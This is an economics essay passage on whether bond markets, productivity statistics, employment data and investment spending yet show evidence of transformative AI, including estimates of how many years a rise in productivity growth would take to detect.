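*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how US government bonds responded to 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields did not rise around the disappointing releases.

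On the simplest reading, good news about AI lowered investors' expectations of growth or made extreme outcomes seem less likely. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, such as that AI might direct income to wealthy people who save most of it, or might make government debt safer. Kung and Paron develop the idea that AI makes government debt safer in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. When growth speeds up, tax revenue rises much more than government spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion and, if markets fully priced it in, lower nominal yields by about 0.7 percentage points. The calculation allows for growth to push up real interest rates.

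If this is right, AI has two opposing effects on government bond yields, but the tracker counts only a rise in yields as evidence. The safest conclusion is that investors respond to AI news, though what they expect from AI is much less clear.

Real rates have also been high for other reasons. According to Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields Boring But Valuable*, the yield on ten-year inflation-linked American bonds reached a record 4.41% in January 2000, during the internet boom. By the tracker's logic, that was evidence of an approaching explosion, but none came. A 2026 Reuters column linked rising long-term yields to AI spending but added that inflation from higher oil prices had made the rise larger. Heavy corporate borrowing for AI investment can raise rates whether or not the investment pays off.

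### Why the national accounts lag behind the laboratories

METR dates the faster pace of progress at Anthropic to October 2025. Nine months later, the tracker's three measures of output and productivity growth were all neutral. In a July note, the Federal Reserve (2026) found limited signs of broad transformation in data on output and jobs, and real effects were concentrated in certain parts of the economy.

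Part of the delay comes from adoption, because a better model affects national output only after a company releases it and other firms learn to use it. The Lab's overview page reports conflicting survey results, with two surveys showing use of generative AI at work climbing toward 50% and another showing a decline.

Large changes in a small part of the economy barely affect the total. *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, tracks employment at 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has shrunk by 3.8% a year since November 2022, while in the least exposed it has grown by 2.0% a year. But this age group made up only 7.4% of the sample, so even if everyone in it had been in the most exposed jobs, a gap of 5.8 points would have changed total employment growth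 by only about 0.4 points a year. The cause of the decline is also uncertain, since the note cites a study that attributes the fall in junior hiring in exposed jobs to remote work.

If AI halved the cost of writing software, and software development made up 2% of the economy's costs, the economy would make a one-time saving of 1% of all costs. Spread over three years, that would add about a third of a percentage point to annual productivity growth.

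Economists would have trouble noticing a small increase in productivity growth. Suppose that growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and that the observer knows its old average. With the same error rates as in the earlier calculations for AI data, detecting an increase of D percentage points takes about 6.18/D² years. An increase of half a point would take about 25 years to detect, one point about 6 years, and two points about a year and a half. Explosive growth would eventually be obvious, but economists might not detect it in its first years.

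A short burst of growth can also mislead. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* checked the futurist Ray Kurzweil's growth forecasts and found only two years in which American output grew by more than 3.5%: 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

Spending on AI shows up sooner than its benefits because firms have to buy computers and electricity before they can produce anything. This matches the July readings, which were mild for equipment, software and electricity and neutral for output and productivity. But an investment boom looks the same at this stage whether or not it leads to faster growth. Information-processing equipment's share of business equipment has only returned to its high point of the early 2000s, after which it fell until 2015.

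The delay in confirming faster productivity growth could use up most of the time available for a response. In an illustrative calculation by Davidson and colleagues that assumes no bottlenecks, AI takes over all software research and a small fraction of other work, and output becomes infinite within six years. An observer would also need six years to confirm a one-percentage-point rise in productivity growth.

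Some gains may never appear in the accounts, which record what people pay for a service but not what it is worth to them beyond that. The Lab has begun asking people how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI. Its estimate of the total benefit grew between July 2025 and March 2026, mostly because the value per user rose. That value fell slightly from March to July 2026.
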